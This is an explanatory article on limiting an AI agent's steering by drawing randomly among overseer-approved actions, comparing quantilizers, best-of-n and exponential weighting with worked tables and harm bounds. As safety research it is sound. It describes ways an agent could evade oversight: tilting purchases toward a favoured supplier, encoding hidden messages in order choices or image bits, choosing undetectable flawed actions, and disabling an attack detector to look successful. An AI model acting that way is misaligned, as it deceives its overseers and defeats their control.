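# Random selection among approved actions as a limit on an AI agent's steering

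## What an agent can still choose when every action needs approval

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as sending messages, running code or buying things. A common way to keep an agent safe is to have a person or another system review each action it proposes and allow only those that pass. The agent still chooses which of the acceptable actions to propose, so an agent with a goal that nobody intended could pursue that goal through its choices. Random selection among approved actions is a further restriction meant to limit this freedom.

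The *overseer* is the person or system that accepts or rejects each action the agent proposes. It might be a manager, a second AI model or a list of fixed rules. The *approved set* contains every action the overseer would accept in a given situation, usually many more than the one it sees. If a manager would sign for any of eight office chairs, all eight are in the approved set, even though the agent puts only one on the form. *Steering* is the influence that the agent's own goal has on outcomes through its choice within the approved set. "Goal" here includes any habit left over from training that keeps tilting the choice in one direction, whether or not the agent could describe it.

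### Conditioning on approval

Measuring steering requires a baseline for what would have happened without it. This baseline is the *base distribution*, written D, a probability distribution over actions from which the candidates come. People trust D to produce harmful actions only rarely. An office might build D from records of what careful employees did in the same job.

Suppose the records show that employees bought printer paper from a supplier called Alder half the time, from Birch a quarter of the time, and from Cedar and Dogwood an eighth of the time each. Birch has started delivering late, so the overseer now rejects it. *Conditioning* on approval means removing Birch and rescaling the other probabilities so that they add up to one. They currently add up to 3/4, so dividing each by 3/4 gives Alder 2/3, Cedar 1/6 and Dogwood 1/6. Alder is still four times as likely as Cedar, because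 nobody's preference among the three remaining suppliers affected the result.

An agent that can choose freely doesn't have to follow those proportions. It can propose Dogwood every time, and an overseer with no objection to Dogwood will approve it every time.

### Counting choices in bits

A *bit of selection* is one halving of the possibilities. Picking one of eight options takes three halvings (eight to four, four to two, two to one), so it is three bits. In general, picking one of N equally likely options is log₂ N bits.

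The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used bits to measure goal-directed behaviour in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure starts with the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved. The number of bits is the base-two logarithm of one divided by that fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the fraction is one quarter and the measure is two bits. The same post suggests replacing the plain count with a default distribution, so that two bits means the default process had a one in four chance of doing at least as well.

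In the paper supplier example, the conditional distribution can serve as the default. An agent that wants Dogwood and gets it has reached an outcome with a default probability of 1/6, which is about 2.6 bits of steering. An agent that wants Alder and gets it has used only about 0.6 bits, because Alder was the likely result anyway.

Bits measure how narrow a choice is, not how much depends on it. Choosing one of eight near-identical staplers takes three bits and hardly matters, but Yudkowsky's example of a single bit is a switch that determines whether the world survives. The number of bits also depends on the default, and one reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that working out the correct default is more or less the whole difficulty. This objection matters a good deal for random selection, because somebody has to choose the base distribution that serves as the default.

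### Ten purchases

An AI office assistant might have ten purchases to make in a month. For each one, the same eight suppliers have offers that meet the overseer's requirements: the price is within budget, the goods will arrive on time, and the supplier is on the company's list. The overseer reads each order and correctly approves it.

Each purchase gives the agent three bits of free choice, so ten purchases give it 30. There are 8¹⁰, or 1,073,741,824, ways to fill in the month's orders, and the overseer would approve every purchase in each of them. The agent picks one, and the overseer never compares it with the others.

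Suppose the agent favours Dogwood. Giving Dogwood all ten orders would use the full 30 bits, and anybody who glanced at the list would notice. A milder tilt uses fewer bits and is harder to see. If the agent chose uniformly at random, Dogwood would get 1.25 orders on average, and five or more about once in 225 months. Arranging for Dogwood to get at least half the orders therefore takes slightly less than eight of the agent's 30 bits. That might look odd to a reviewer who already suspected Dogwood, but it would look less odd to one with no particular supplier in mind, because the chance that *some* supplier out of the eight gets five or more orders is about one in 28.

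The agent can do better by aiming for large orders instead of many orders. It could give Dogwood the three largest orders of the month, which could account for most of the money, and spread the other seven among its competitors. Getting three particular orders takes nine bits (one chance in 512). But three orders out of ten wouldn't look strange in the review, because chance alone gives Dogwood at least that many in roughly one month out of eight.

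Deployed models do sometimes favour one company without disclosing it, though the documented case concerns advice. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, reports that Anthropic's model Claude gave a lower probability of the AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not Google or OpenAI.

The agent could also use the 30 bits for something other than favouring a supplier. Five bits are enough to specify a letter, so the month's orders could spell out a six-letter word to somebody who knew the code and look like ordinary shopping to everybody else. Yudkowsky raises the same difficulty with coins, asking how anyone can know that a mind did not want exactly the random-looking string that thirty flips produced. Reviewing approved actions in bulk helps when the reviewer has some idea of the goal to test for,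 but otherwise there is no particular pattern to look for.

### Why the overseer may misjudge a single action

In the purchasing example, the overseer judged every order correctly. In harder work the overseer makes mistakes, so the approved set includes harmful actions as well as harmless ones.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents, which take the actions that a trusted human would rate highly after some thought. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda on aligning advanced machine learning systems, point out that this depends on the human being able to judge the agent's work. Even a human who is more intelligent than the agent may be unable to do this, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Taylor et al. give the example of a system trained to write original novels. It may be much less intelligent than its human reader and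 still plagiarise a book, rewording it enough to defeat a text search. The reader would recognise the copying with both books side by side, but does not know which book to compare.

This is the *informed oversight problem*, in which an overseer may be unable to judge an action without knowing how the agent produced it. Taylor et al. distinguish it from scalable oversight, where the problem is that human feedback is expensive. Here, even if feedback were cheap and plentiful, the overseer could still miss something important about the action.

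They also give a less realistic but cleaner case in which no amount of intelligence helps the overseer. One system produces pictures of cats, and a second has to make sure that the first isn't hiding messages to a third party in the lowest-order bits of the image, which change a pixel's shade too slightly for anyone to see. In a picture with no hidden message, those bits are random. If the first system encrypts its message with the third party's public key, the bits look random too, and the overseer can't tell the difference without the private key, however long it examines the picture.

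Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an article from a wiki on AI alignment, states the condition more exactly. Let U(y) be the true value of an action y and B(y) the overseer's rating of it. Training an agent on B(y) amounts to training it on U(y) only if B(y) is a good estimate of U(y) *from the agent's point of view*, given everything the agent knows. This can fail even when the overseer is smarter than the agent, because the agent may have thought of things while choosing y that the overseer never considers.

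In one of the article's examples, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands over part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but may arrive at a different solution, and so cannot tell whether the agent's fragment extends to a complete one. The agent can settle this by revealing the rest of the grid. It cannot do the same for the cat picture, because there is no short proof that a picture contains no message. An agent that had hidden a message could prove it by revealing the text and showing that encrypting it with the public key gives exactly the bits in the picture. Most real decisions probably involve both arguments in favour that the agent can readily supply and arguments against that the overseer would somehow have to draw out of it.

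Christiano has suggested training the agent to produce a report with each action, such as a list of the books that a novel borrows from. Taylor et al. consider this a plausible line of research but find it unclear what the report should contain. A report designed to expose plagiarism and hidden messages might omit another kind of problem that nobody had anticipated.

The overseer could also reject anything it does not understand. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano illustrated the drawback of that policy with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. It is also unclear what the policy would mean in practice, since every action has some consequences that the overseer foresees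 and others that it does not. Relying on track record ("designs like this have worked before") loosens the restriction but brings back the original worry, because the agent may know why this design differs from the earlier ones.

### Who thinks of the action

Approving an agent's ideas may be more dangerous than approving one's own, even when the overseer applies the same standard to both. People often approve their own ideas without foreseeing every consequence, and this seems tolerable. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI alignment, suggested in a discussion of informed oversight that a process that proposes actions may pick the ones whose bad effects the overseer cannot foresee, a risk that is absent when overseers think of the actions themselves.

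Suppose one in every 1,024 actions that look acceptable has a serious flaw that the overseer cannot see. An overseer who thinks up her own actions, and whose ideas are no more prone to the flaw than any others, will choose a flawed action about once in 1,024 decisions. An agent that can recognise the flawed actions and has a reason to prefer them can use ten bits of selection to propose one every time. The overseer is equally good at spotting flaws in both cases.

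The agent does not need to be hostile for this to happen. Suppose an owner wants an agent to protect a network, and rewards it whenever the network appears not to have been attacked. Training then favours whatever produces that appearance, and disabling the attack detector does so very well. Overseers' own ideas are not automatically safe either. A person who runs a powerful search over millions of options and takes whichever looks best can get the same sort of result, because the search generates proposals in the same way.

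Training material can also pass screening and still do harm, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

Many strategies look good to the overseer, some of them are bad, and the agent may choose among them arbitrarily. In *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, Jessica Taylor tried to fix this by changing how the agent chooses, while leaving the overseer's judgment as it is. The agent produces a probability distribution over answers instead of a single answer. Under the scoring rule, the best distribution stays fairly close to a reference distribution and gives extra weight to highly rated answers.

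A reply to the post pointed out that spreading the choice out helps only if bad answers are rare among those that look good, and they may not be. A sound plan might have to get every step right, while a plan with one subtle bug can vary freely in all its other steps. Buggy plans would then greatly outnumber sound ones, and a random pick would usually be buggy. Taylor's version is also difficult in practice because it still relies on the agent to spread the choice out, and language models are poor at choosing randomly when asked to.

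In the proposal examined here, the overseer still decides which actions are acceptable, but the agent no longer chooses among them. Instead, a random draw from the base distribution selects the action. The draw is restricted to the acceptable actions or, in a variant called quantilization, to the best-scoring fraction.

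## How random selection from approved actions works

A program draws one action from the base distribution D and submits it to the overseer. If the overseer rejects the action, the program discards it and draws again. The program executes the first action the overseer accepts, without anyone comparing it with the others that would have passed.

Suppose a customer has complained about a late parcel and an office assistant has to reply. D comes from what careful employees wrote in similar cases. A separate model gives each reply a *proxy score*, which here predicts how pleased the customer will be. This may differ from what the company wants. All the numbers are invented.

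| Reply | Base probability | Overseer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the standard "please be patient" note | 45% | rejects | 2 |
| Apologise and give the new delivery date | 30% | accepts | 5 |
| Apologise and add a voucher | 12% | accepts | 6 |
| Refund the order | 8% | accepts | 8 |
| Promise delivery tomorrow | 5% | rejects | 9 |

The overseer rejects the note because this customer has already received it twice, and rejects the promise because nobody has checked it with the depot. Even careful employees sometimes make such promises, which please customers at first but disappoint them the next day.

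### Drawing until something passes

The *approval rate*, p, is the share of draws from D that the overseer accepts. Here it is 30% + 12% + 8%, or one half. The program executes an approved action a with probability

D(a) / p

and a rejected action with probability zero. This is the *conditional draw*, and it rescales the probabilities just as in the paper supplier example.

The division by p comes from redrawing after each rejection, as the refund shows. The program draws the refund in the first round with probability 0.08. It reaches the second round only if the overseer rejects the first draw, which happens with probability 0.5, so the second round adds 0.5 × 0.08. The third adds 0.25 × 0.08, and so on. The total is 0.08 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), which is 0.16, or 0.08 divided by one half. The probabilities of the new delivery date and the voucher double in the same way, to 60% and 24%.

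The average number of reviews is 1/p, which is two in this case. An overseer who accepts only 1% of draws has to review a hundred on average, and roughly one time in twenty will need more than 300. A working system therefore needs a limit on the number of draws, after which it *abstains* by returning no action or asking a human. The limit doesn't distort the choice, because when an action passes, its probability is still proportional to D.

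Statisticians call this technique rejection sampling, and programmers have long used it to filter the output of language models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The filter sets the probability of any sentence with a curse word to zero and multiplies the probabilities of all other sentences by the same factor.

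*KL divergence* measures how far a new distribution departs from an old one. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each action's new probability divided by its old one. Base-two logarithms give the result in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Under the conditional draw, the probability of every surviving action grows by the same factor, 1/p, so the KL divergence is log₂(1/p), or one bit in the example. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the same formula for taking the first sample that lands in a chosen subset, and uses it to measure how much optimisation the choice involved.

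Real overseers are less consistent than the one in the table. If the overseer accepts each action only with some probability, each action's final probability is proportional to D(a) times its chance of acceptance. Suppose the overseer accepts the unchecked promise one time in ten. Its weight is then 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, against 0.5 for the three good replies together, so the program sends the promise about 1% of the time. An agent that could write its own proposals could get the promise sent far more often by resubmitting it until the overseer accepted it, which would take ten attempts on average.

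### The quantilizer

Once an action has passed, its score doesn't affect how likely the conditional draw is to pick it. The refund scores higher than the new delivery date, but the program sends it about a quarter as often because that is how often employees sent it. Several other rules use the score to choose among the approved actions while keeping some of the randomness.

A *quantilizer* draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by score. Under the definition in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), it sorts the actions from highest to lowest score, breaking ties arbitrarily, and goes down the list until their base probabilities add up to q. Each action entirely inside this top slice gets its base probability D(a) divided by q, and every action below the slice gets zero. An action that straddles the edge gets the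 remaining probability.

With q = 0.1, the promise comes first and takes up 0.05 of the slice, so its new probability is 0.05/0.1, or 50%. The refund comes next with a base probability of 0.08, but only 0.05 of the slice is left, so it also gets 50%. The other three replies get 0%.

The parameter q sets how strongly the quantilizer favors high-scoring actions. At q = 1 it samples directly from D, and as q approaches zero its choice approaches the highest-scoring action that D can produce. For values in between, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under D. The proof that a quantilizer limits expected harm depends on this cap.

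Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If it always takes the highest-scoring plan, it may well find one that causes a crash. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, ranking them by expected utility, and picking at random from those near the top. The ranking makes the result more useful than imitating humans, and the weighting keeps bizarre plans rare.

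Except in toy examples, nobody can list every action and add up the probabilities. One alternative is to draw a large batch of actions from D, sort it by score and pick at random from the top tenth. Another, which Carey used, is to take recorded demonstrations, keep the top fraction and train a model to imitate them. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a cruder method, which prompts a language model to write as a good person explaining how they would do the task, samples several answers and returns the one with the highest score.

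### Best-of-n

That last method, *best-of-n*, draws n candidates from D and takes the one with the highest score. It is much easier to run than a quantilizer, and the only setting to adjust is n.

The exact probabilities take one subtraction. Let F(a) be the chance that a single draw from D scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two actions have the same score, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that best-of-n returns a with probability

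F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that all n candidates score no higher than a, and the second removes the cases in which they all score lower. For the refund with n = 10, this is 0.95¹⁰ − 0.87¹⁰, or about 35%.

OpenAI describes best-of-n as roughly taking the top 1/n of the distribution, but the match is not exact. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 sends only the promise or the refund, while best-of-10 has a 25% chance of drawing neither in ten tries and sending something more ordinary.

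Best-of-n also cannot make any action or set of actions more than n times as likely as under D. An action can be chosen only if it is among the n candidates, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. In the example, the probability of the promise rises from 5% to 40%, an eightfold increase, where the maximum is tenfold.

For the average departure from D, researchers usually quote the formula

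KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

in nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound and not, as many earlier papers had stated, the exact value. Their counterexample is a fair coin that scores one for heads and zero for tails. However large n gets, the best that selection can do is make heads certain, which is one bit, while the formula keeps growing without limit. On the customer-reply table the gap is small, with a true figure of 1.94 bits against the formula's 2.02. The formula is accurate when each individual output is so unlikely that the same one almost never turns up twice, as is usual with long texts.

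Divergence from D grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so large departures take enormous numbers of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, or about 8.4 nats. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, typically reached around 10 nats in tasks such as summarisation before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach 10 nats.

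### Exponential weighting

The quantilizer and best-of-n use only the order of the scores. *Exponential weighting* uses their size as well. It gives each action the probability

D(a) × exp(score(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The dial is β. A very large β leaves D almost unchanged, and a very small one puts nearly all the probability on the top score. At β = 2, every two extra points multiply an action's odds by e, about 2.7.

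The formula is the solution to a simple trade-off. Suppose a designer wants a distribution P with a high average score, but charges it β points for every nat by which it departs from D. The quantity to maximise is

average score under P − β × KL(P from D).

Let P* be the exponentially weighted distribution. Writing out the logarithms turns the same quantity into β log Z − β × KL(P from P*). The first term doesn't depend on P. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when P and P* are identical, so P* is the unique optimum. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, include a proof and note that standard methods for training language models on human preferences have this objective. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the optimum collapses onto the single highest-scoring output. Taylor's entropy proposal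 has the same kind of solution, which *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* describes as similar to quantilization but somewhat different mathematically.

Exponential weighting differs from the quantilizer and best-of-n in that β alone doesn't cap how much likelier an action can become. Suppose the scoring model overrates the promise even more and gives it 19 points instead of 9. The promise was already at the top of the ranking, so the quantilizer and best-of-n choose it with the same probability as before. Exponential weighting with β = 2 raises its probability from 28% to 98%.

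In the toy model in Dandapanthula and colleagues, the base model rarely produces a bad output, but an automated judge mistakenly scores bad outputs higher than others by a fixed margin. If bad outputs have a base probability of one in a thousand and the margin is one point, setting β to 1/7 makes them more than half of the new model's outputs, a more than five-hundredfold increase.

Replacing each score with its rank removes most of this problem. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), an output's reward is the fraction of the base model's outputs that it beats, so no reward can exceed 1. With β = 0.1, only the top 23% of outputs gain probability, and with β = 0.01, only the top 5% do. The exponential weighting also means that no output can become more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the base model. Exponential weighting on ranks is therefore close to a quantilizer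 with a gradual cutoff, with β in the role of q.

On a small table, the accept-or-discard loop draws from P* exactly. It draws an action from D and accepts it with probability exp((score − top score)/β), so the promise is always accepted and the refund is accepted 61% of the time. At β = 2 this takes between five and six draws on average. But the loop requires the highest possible score, and it slows down rapidly as β shrinks. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains that choosing even the next token correctly would mean summing over every possible continuation of the text.

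The usual workaround is *soft best-of-n*, which draws n candidates from D and picks one at random, with probabilities weighted exponentially by score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an upper bound on the distance from the exact distribution that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the customer-reply table at β = 2, the bound is 0.24 bits with ten candidates and less than 0.03 bits with a hundred. Soft best-of-n also brings back the cap of n, since an action can be picked only if it is among the candidates. Khalaf and colleagues get nearly the same result from ordinary best-of-n by drawing the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution and adding one. When the scores are uniformly distributed, this comes within 0.007 nats of the exact distribution.

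### All four rules on the same table

For the complaint about the parcel, the conditional draw uses the overseer and ignores the scores. The other three rules, in their standard form, do the opposite.

| | Base (D) | Conditional draw | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Best-of-10 | Exponential, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard note (rejected) | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0.03% | 7.6% |
| New delivery date | 30% | 60% | 0% | 5.6% | 22.6% |
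| Voucher | 12% | 24% | 0% | 19.2% | 14.9% |
| Refund | 8% | 16% | 50% | 35.0% | 27.0% |
| Promise (rejected) | 5% | 0% | 50% | 40.1% | 27.9% |
| Average score | 4.2 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| KL from D, in bits | 0 | 1.00 | 2.98 | 1.94 | 0.93 |

The conditional draw and exponential weighting have nearly the same KL divergence from D, about one bit. But the agent never sends the unchecked promise under the conditional draw, and sends it more than a quarter of the time under exponential weighting. KL divergence measures the size of a departure from D, not its direction, so two systems with the same KL divergence can differ greatly in safety.

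The scored rules do badly here because the scoring model overrates the promise. The obvious fix is to restrict D to the approved set and then apply the score. Exponential weighting then gives the new delivery date 35%, the voucher 23% and the refund 42%. Best-of-10 sends the refund 83% of the time. The quantilizer always sends it, because the refund makes up 16% of the approved distribution and so fills the whole top tenth. The quantilizer's choice is therefore no longer random in this small example, though a realistic D would have many more actions near the top.

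The order of the two filters can matter. If the quantilizer ran first with q = 0.05, its slice would contain only the promise. The overseer would reject it every time, and the system would have to abstain even though three good replies were available.

Approval and caps can both fail to help when the mistake is about a common action. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) used a similar small table that gives the true value of every output. One proxy score overrated rare, low-quality outputs. As exponential weighting gave that score more weight, the average true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 and later fell to 0.40. Another proxy overrated an output that was already common in the base distribution, and exponential weighting and best-of-n both made results worse as they increasingly favoured that output. A cap of ten times the base probability doesn't restrict an action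 with a base probability above 10%.

### "Acceptable" and "top 10 percent"

An overseer who asks whether a reply is acceptable applies an absolute standard, which any number of actions might meet. A "top 10 percent" cutoff is relative, so 10 percent of D meets it regardless of how good the actions are.

Suppose a customer only wants to know the opening hours, and the overseer would accept any reply in D. Then p is one, and the conditional draw leaves D unchanged. A 0.1-quantilizer still discards nine tenths of the distribution, so errors in the score can affect which reply is sent even though there was little to gain. Suppose instead that a customer writes that a new heater is smoking, and none of the usual replies includes advice to unplug it. The overseer rejects them all and the system abstains, whereas the quantilizer sends one of the best-scoring bad replies.

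Relative standards do have practical advantages. The score only has to rank actions correctly, so nobody has to decide how good an action must be. The designer also knows in advance that the departure from D will be at most log₂(1/q) bits. With an absolute standard, p changes between situations, and the system may sometimes depart from D far more than anyone planned. Recording rejections at least makes this visible, since the share of accepted draws is an estimate of p.

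MIRI's announcement presents quantilization as a formal version of *satisficing*, which means accepting an action that meets some minimum expected utility. That minimum is an absolute standard, so the conditional draw fits the description better. Satisficing alone doesn't determine which of the good-enough actions the agent takes. A satisficing agent might build a second agent that maximises the score, since that would be good enough. Drawing at random from D makes this plan unlikely if it is rare in D.

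A strict overseer can move the system as far from D as a quantilizer with a small q can. An overseer who accepts one draw in a thousand makes the accepted actions a thousand times more likely, which is also the largest increase a quantilizer with q = 0.001 can produce. The difference is that the overseer's judgement selects the actions, and the agent's goal plays no part in the selection as long as the draws really come from D.

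When a system uses both filters, the total departure is exactly the overseer's log₂(1/p) bits plus the score's KL divergence from the conditional draw. For example, two systems that always send the refund both depart from D by 3.64 bits. In the first, the overseer accepts only refunds and contributes all 3.64 bits. In the second, the original overseer contributes one bit and the score, through a 0.1-quantilizer on the approved set, contributes the other 2.64, which are steering if the score reflects an agent's unwanted goal.

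The split is only meaningful if the overseer judges replies independently of the score. An overseer who accepts every reply with a score of 8 or more has an approval rate of 13%, and the conditional draw is then identical to a quantilizer with q = 0.13. This draw would send the unchecked promise 38% of the time.

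## The limit on expected harm, and its assumptions

A limit on expected harm follows in one line of algebra from the quantilizer's 1/q cap on probabilities, and it holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. The limit depends on the average harm of actions drawn from D and on what the score leaves out.

### From a cap on probability to a cap on harm

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, in money or any other unit, with zero for a harmless action. Let Q(a) be the probability that a q-quantilizer picks a. Its expected harm is the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all actions, and since Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q,

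Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The sum on the right is D's expected harm. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times as much harm on average as D, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much. MIRI gave these figures when it announced Taylor's paper. The algebra requires that c(a) is never negative. Otherwise, replacing Q(a) with the larger number D(a)/q could make the sum smaller.

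The parcel example reaches the limit exactly. Suppose every unchecked promise costs the company $40 in compensation and the other replies cost nothing. Employees made the promise 5% of the time, so D's expected cost is $2 per complaint. The 0.1-quantilizer, running without an overseer, makes the promise half the time, so its expected cost is $20 per complaint, ten times D's.

For the conditional draw, the factor is 1/p, by the same argument. This factor is often too pessimistic because the overseer rejects some harmful actions. The exact rate of harmful actions among those approved is D's rate times the share of harmful actions that the overseer accepts, divided by p. The rate therefore rises only if harmful actions pass more often than the average action, and it rises by the full factor of 1/p only if they all pass.

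With both filters, the two factors multiply, giving at most 1/(pq). This assumes approval comes first. If the quantilizer runs first, the overseer's approval rate within the top slice replaces p, and that rate can be much lower than p.

Each halving of q adds one bit of selection and doubles the limit on expected harm. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* treats this as a poor tradeoff, because ten bits is not much selection but raises the limit to 1,024 times D's expected harm.

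### One undetected harm in 10,000

An *undetected harm* is harm from an action that the overseer accepts because inspection doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose one draw in 10,000 from D would cause an undetected harm, and the overseer accepts one draw in five, so p is 0.2. The table covers a single decision.

| Who or what picks the action | Largest possible increase over D | Chance of undetected harm |
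|---|---|---|
| Draw from D | none | 0.0001 |
| Conditional draw | 5 times | 0.0005 |
| 0.1-quantilizer on the approved set | 50 times | at most 0.005 |
| Agent, from 100 approved draws | 500 times | up to about 0.05 |
| Agent, from the whole approved set | no limit | up to 1 |

The conditional draw's figure is exact, because by definition every undetected harm passes review. The quantilizer's figure is a worst case, in which all the harmful actions score in the top tenth. If scores were unrelated to harm, the chance would stay at 0.0005.

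The fourth row is for an agent that can recognise the harmful actions and wants one. It succeeds if at least one of the 100 approved draws is harmful, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 4.9%. It would need about 1,400 approved draws for an even chance. An agent that can propose anything in the approved set could choose a harmful action on its first try.

The table leaves out the harm that the overseer catches, so its second row might suggest that the overseer makes matters worse. If another 1% of draws from D were harmful in ways that the overseer could see, drawing from D alone would cause harm about once in 99 decisions, compared with once in 2,000 for the conditional draw.

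Stricter approval helps only if it rejects more of the harmful actions. If an overseer accepts only one draw in a thousand but still misses the same harmful actions, they rise to one in ten of the accepted actions. This could happen if the overseer requires a feature that all the harmful actions share, such as an unusually thorough justification.

These figures are all averages, so they don't limit how bad a single outcome can be. If the undetected harm costs $200,000, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1,000 per decision, but one decision in 200 might still cost the full amount. Over a series of decisions, the factors can multiply.

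### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

The q-quantilizer has the highest average score of all rules that keep expected harm to at most 1/q times the expected harm under D, however harmful each action turns out to be.

Suppose a rule S meets the limit for every possible assignment of harm to actions. One possible assignment puts all the harm on a single action a, and S meets the limit in that case only if it picks a with probability at most D(a)/q. The same is true for every other action, so the limit on harm and the cap on probabilities are the same condition. The second step finds the highest average score under those caps. A rule reaches it by giving the top-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is how a quantilizer works.

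The customer replies from the parcel example show the size of the advantage. Without an overseer, exponential weighting at β = 2 makes the unchecked promise 5.6 times as likely as under D and averages a score of 6.8. A quantilizer with the same maximum increase in probability (q = 0.18) averages 7.7. Best-of-10 makes the promise eight times as likely and averages 7.8, while the matching quantilizer averages 8.4.

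The same result also gives a guarantee about value. Suppose an action's true value is its score minus some hidden harm, which is known only to be non-negative and to average at most k under D. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the action whose probability the rule raises by the largest factor relative to D. If that factor is t, the expected harm is tk, so the rule guarantees an average true value of at least its average score minus tk. Among rules with the same t, the quantilizer with q = 1/t has the highest average score, so some quantilizer always has the best guarantee.

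The right q depends on k. The next table gives the guaranteed value for three settings, with the three approved replies as the base distribution. With q = 0.16, the quantilizer always sends the refund.

| Average hidden cost, k | q = 1 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.62 | 6.55 | **7.38** |
| 0.5 | 5.22 | **5.55** | 4.88 |
| 1.0 | **4.72** | 4.30 | 1.75 |

The figures in bold are the best that any q can achieve. A designer can use a small q if they trust the score, but should leave the base distribution unchanged if they distrust it. If even the best figure is below the value of doing nothing, the system should abstain.

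Always sending the refund is defensible here only because employees sent it fairly often. When there are very many possible actions, each has a tiny base probability, and a rule that always picks the same one increases its probability enormously. Carey points out that the same problem affects methods that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to the demonstrations. With a continuous range of actions, each has a base probability of zero, and these methods put no limit on hidden harm.

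This is also why quantilizers don't just take the action at the 99th percentile. That action could be the harmful one, and the rule would then take it every time. Sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles would leave out the most extreme 1%, but it would concentrate the choice in 9% of D's probability instead of 10%. The limit would rise from 10 times D's expected harm to 11.1 times, and the average score would fall. Leaving out the top 1% is therefore worse unless the designer has reason to think the harm is concentrated there.

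### Where the costly actions rank

There often is some such reason. A score and the true value may agree well over ordinary actions and come apart only when something pushes the score to an extreme. Suppose that D contains three kinds of plan:

- ordinary plans, 94.9% of draws, with a score and true value of 5
- good plans, 5% of draws, with a score and true value of 8
- exploits, 0.1% of draws, with a score of 10 and a true value of −50

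Here is the average true value for several settings of q.

| q | Exploits chosen | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 5.2 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 6.8 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −50 |

Quantilization works well here only when q is somewhere between 0.01 and 0.5. At q = 0.5 it does little harm but also brings little benefit, because ordinary plans fill most of the slice. At q = 0.01, exploits make up too much of the slice. Choosing a value in between requires a rough idea of how common exploits are, which can't be judged from the score alone because an exploit looks like an unusually good plan.

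If there were no good plans, and ordinary plans made up the other 99.9% of draws, every q below 1 would do worse than D, because selecting for a higher score would only make the exploits more likely. The problem would then be in the score rather than the selection rule.

One alternative is to sample from all actions that score within, say, 10% of the maximum. This avoids filling the slice with mediocre plans, but it is more likely to leave only bad ones. In this example the maximum is 10, so the cutoff is 9, and every plan that passes is an exploit.

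The designer may be able to change the task instead. Suppose the goal is to make one paperclip, the score cannot go above 1, and the agent has wire and simple tools. People can see that an ordinary plan would score close to 1. There are probably many similar plans, and the cap prevents an exploit from scoring much higher than they do. The slice then consists mostly of ordinary ways to bend wire. This relies on people being right that an easy, safe plan exists, which seems a reasonable assumption for making a paperclip but much less so for curing a disease.

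### What the score leaves out

So far the hidden part of an action's value has always been a harm. Carey drops this assumption in what he calls the *robust reward problem*. An action's true performance is U(a) + I(a), where U is the explicit reward (the proxy score) and I is an implicit reward, positive or negative, that the designer never wrote down. The agent is given U and the base distribution, which comes from human demonstrations, and has to choose a rule that does well for every I it cannot exclude.

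Without any restriction on I, no rule could guarantee anything. Carey therefore assumes that the demonstrations are *k-adequate*, meaning that the average of I under D is at least −k. A teacher may forget to mention something important, but must then show it in the demonstrations. For example, someone who never tells a new driver to stop at red lights should at least stop at them when demonstrating. Each rule's guarantee then depends on how high and how low the values of I can be.

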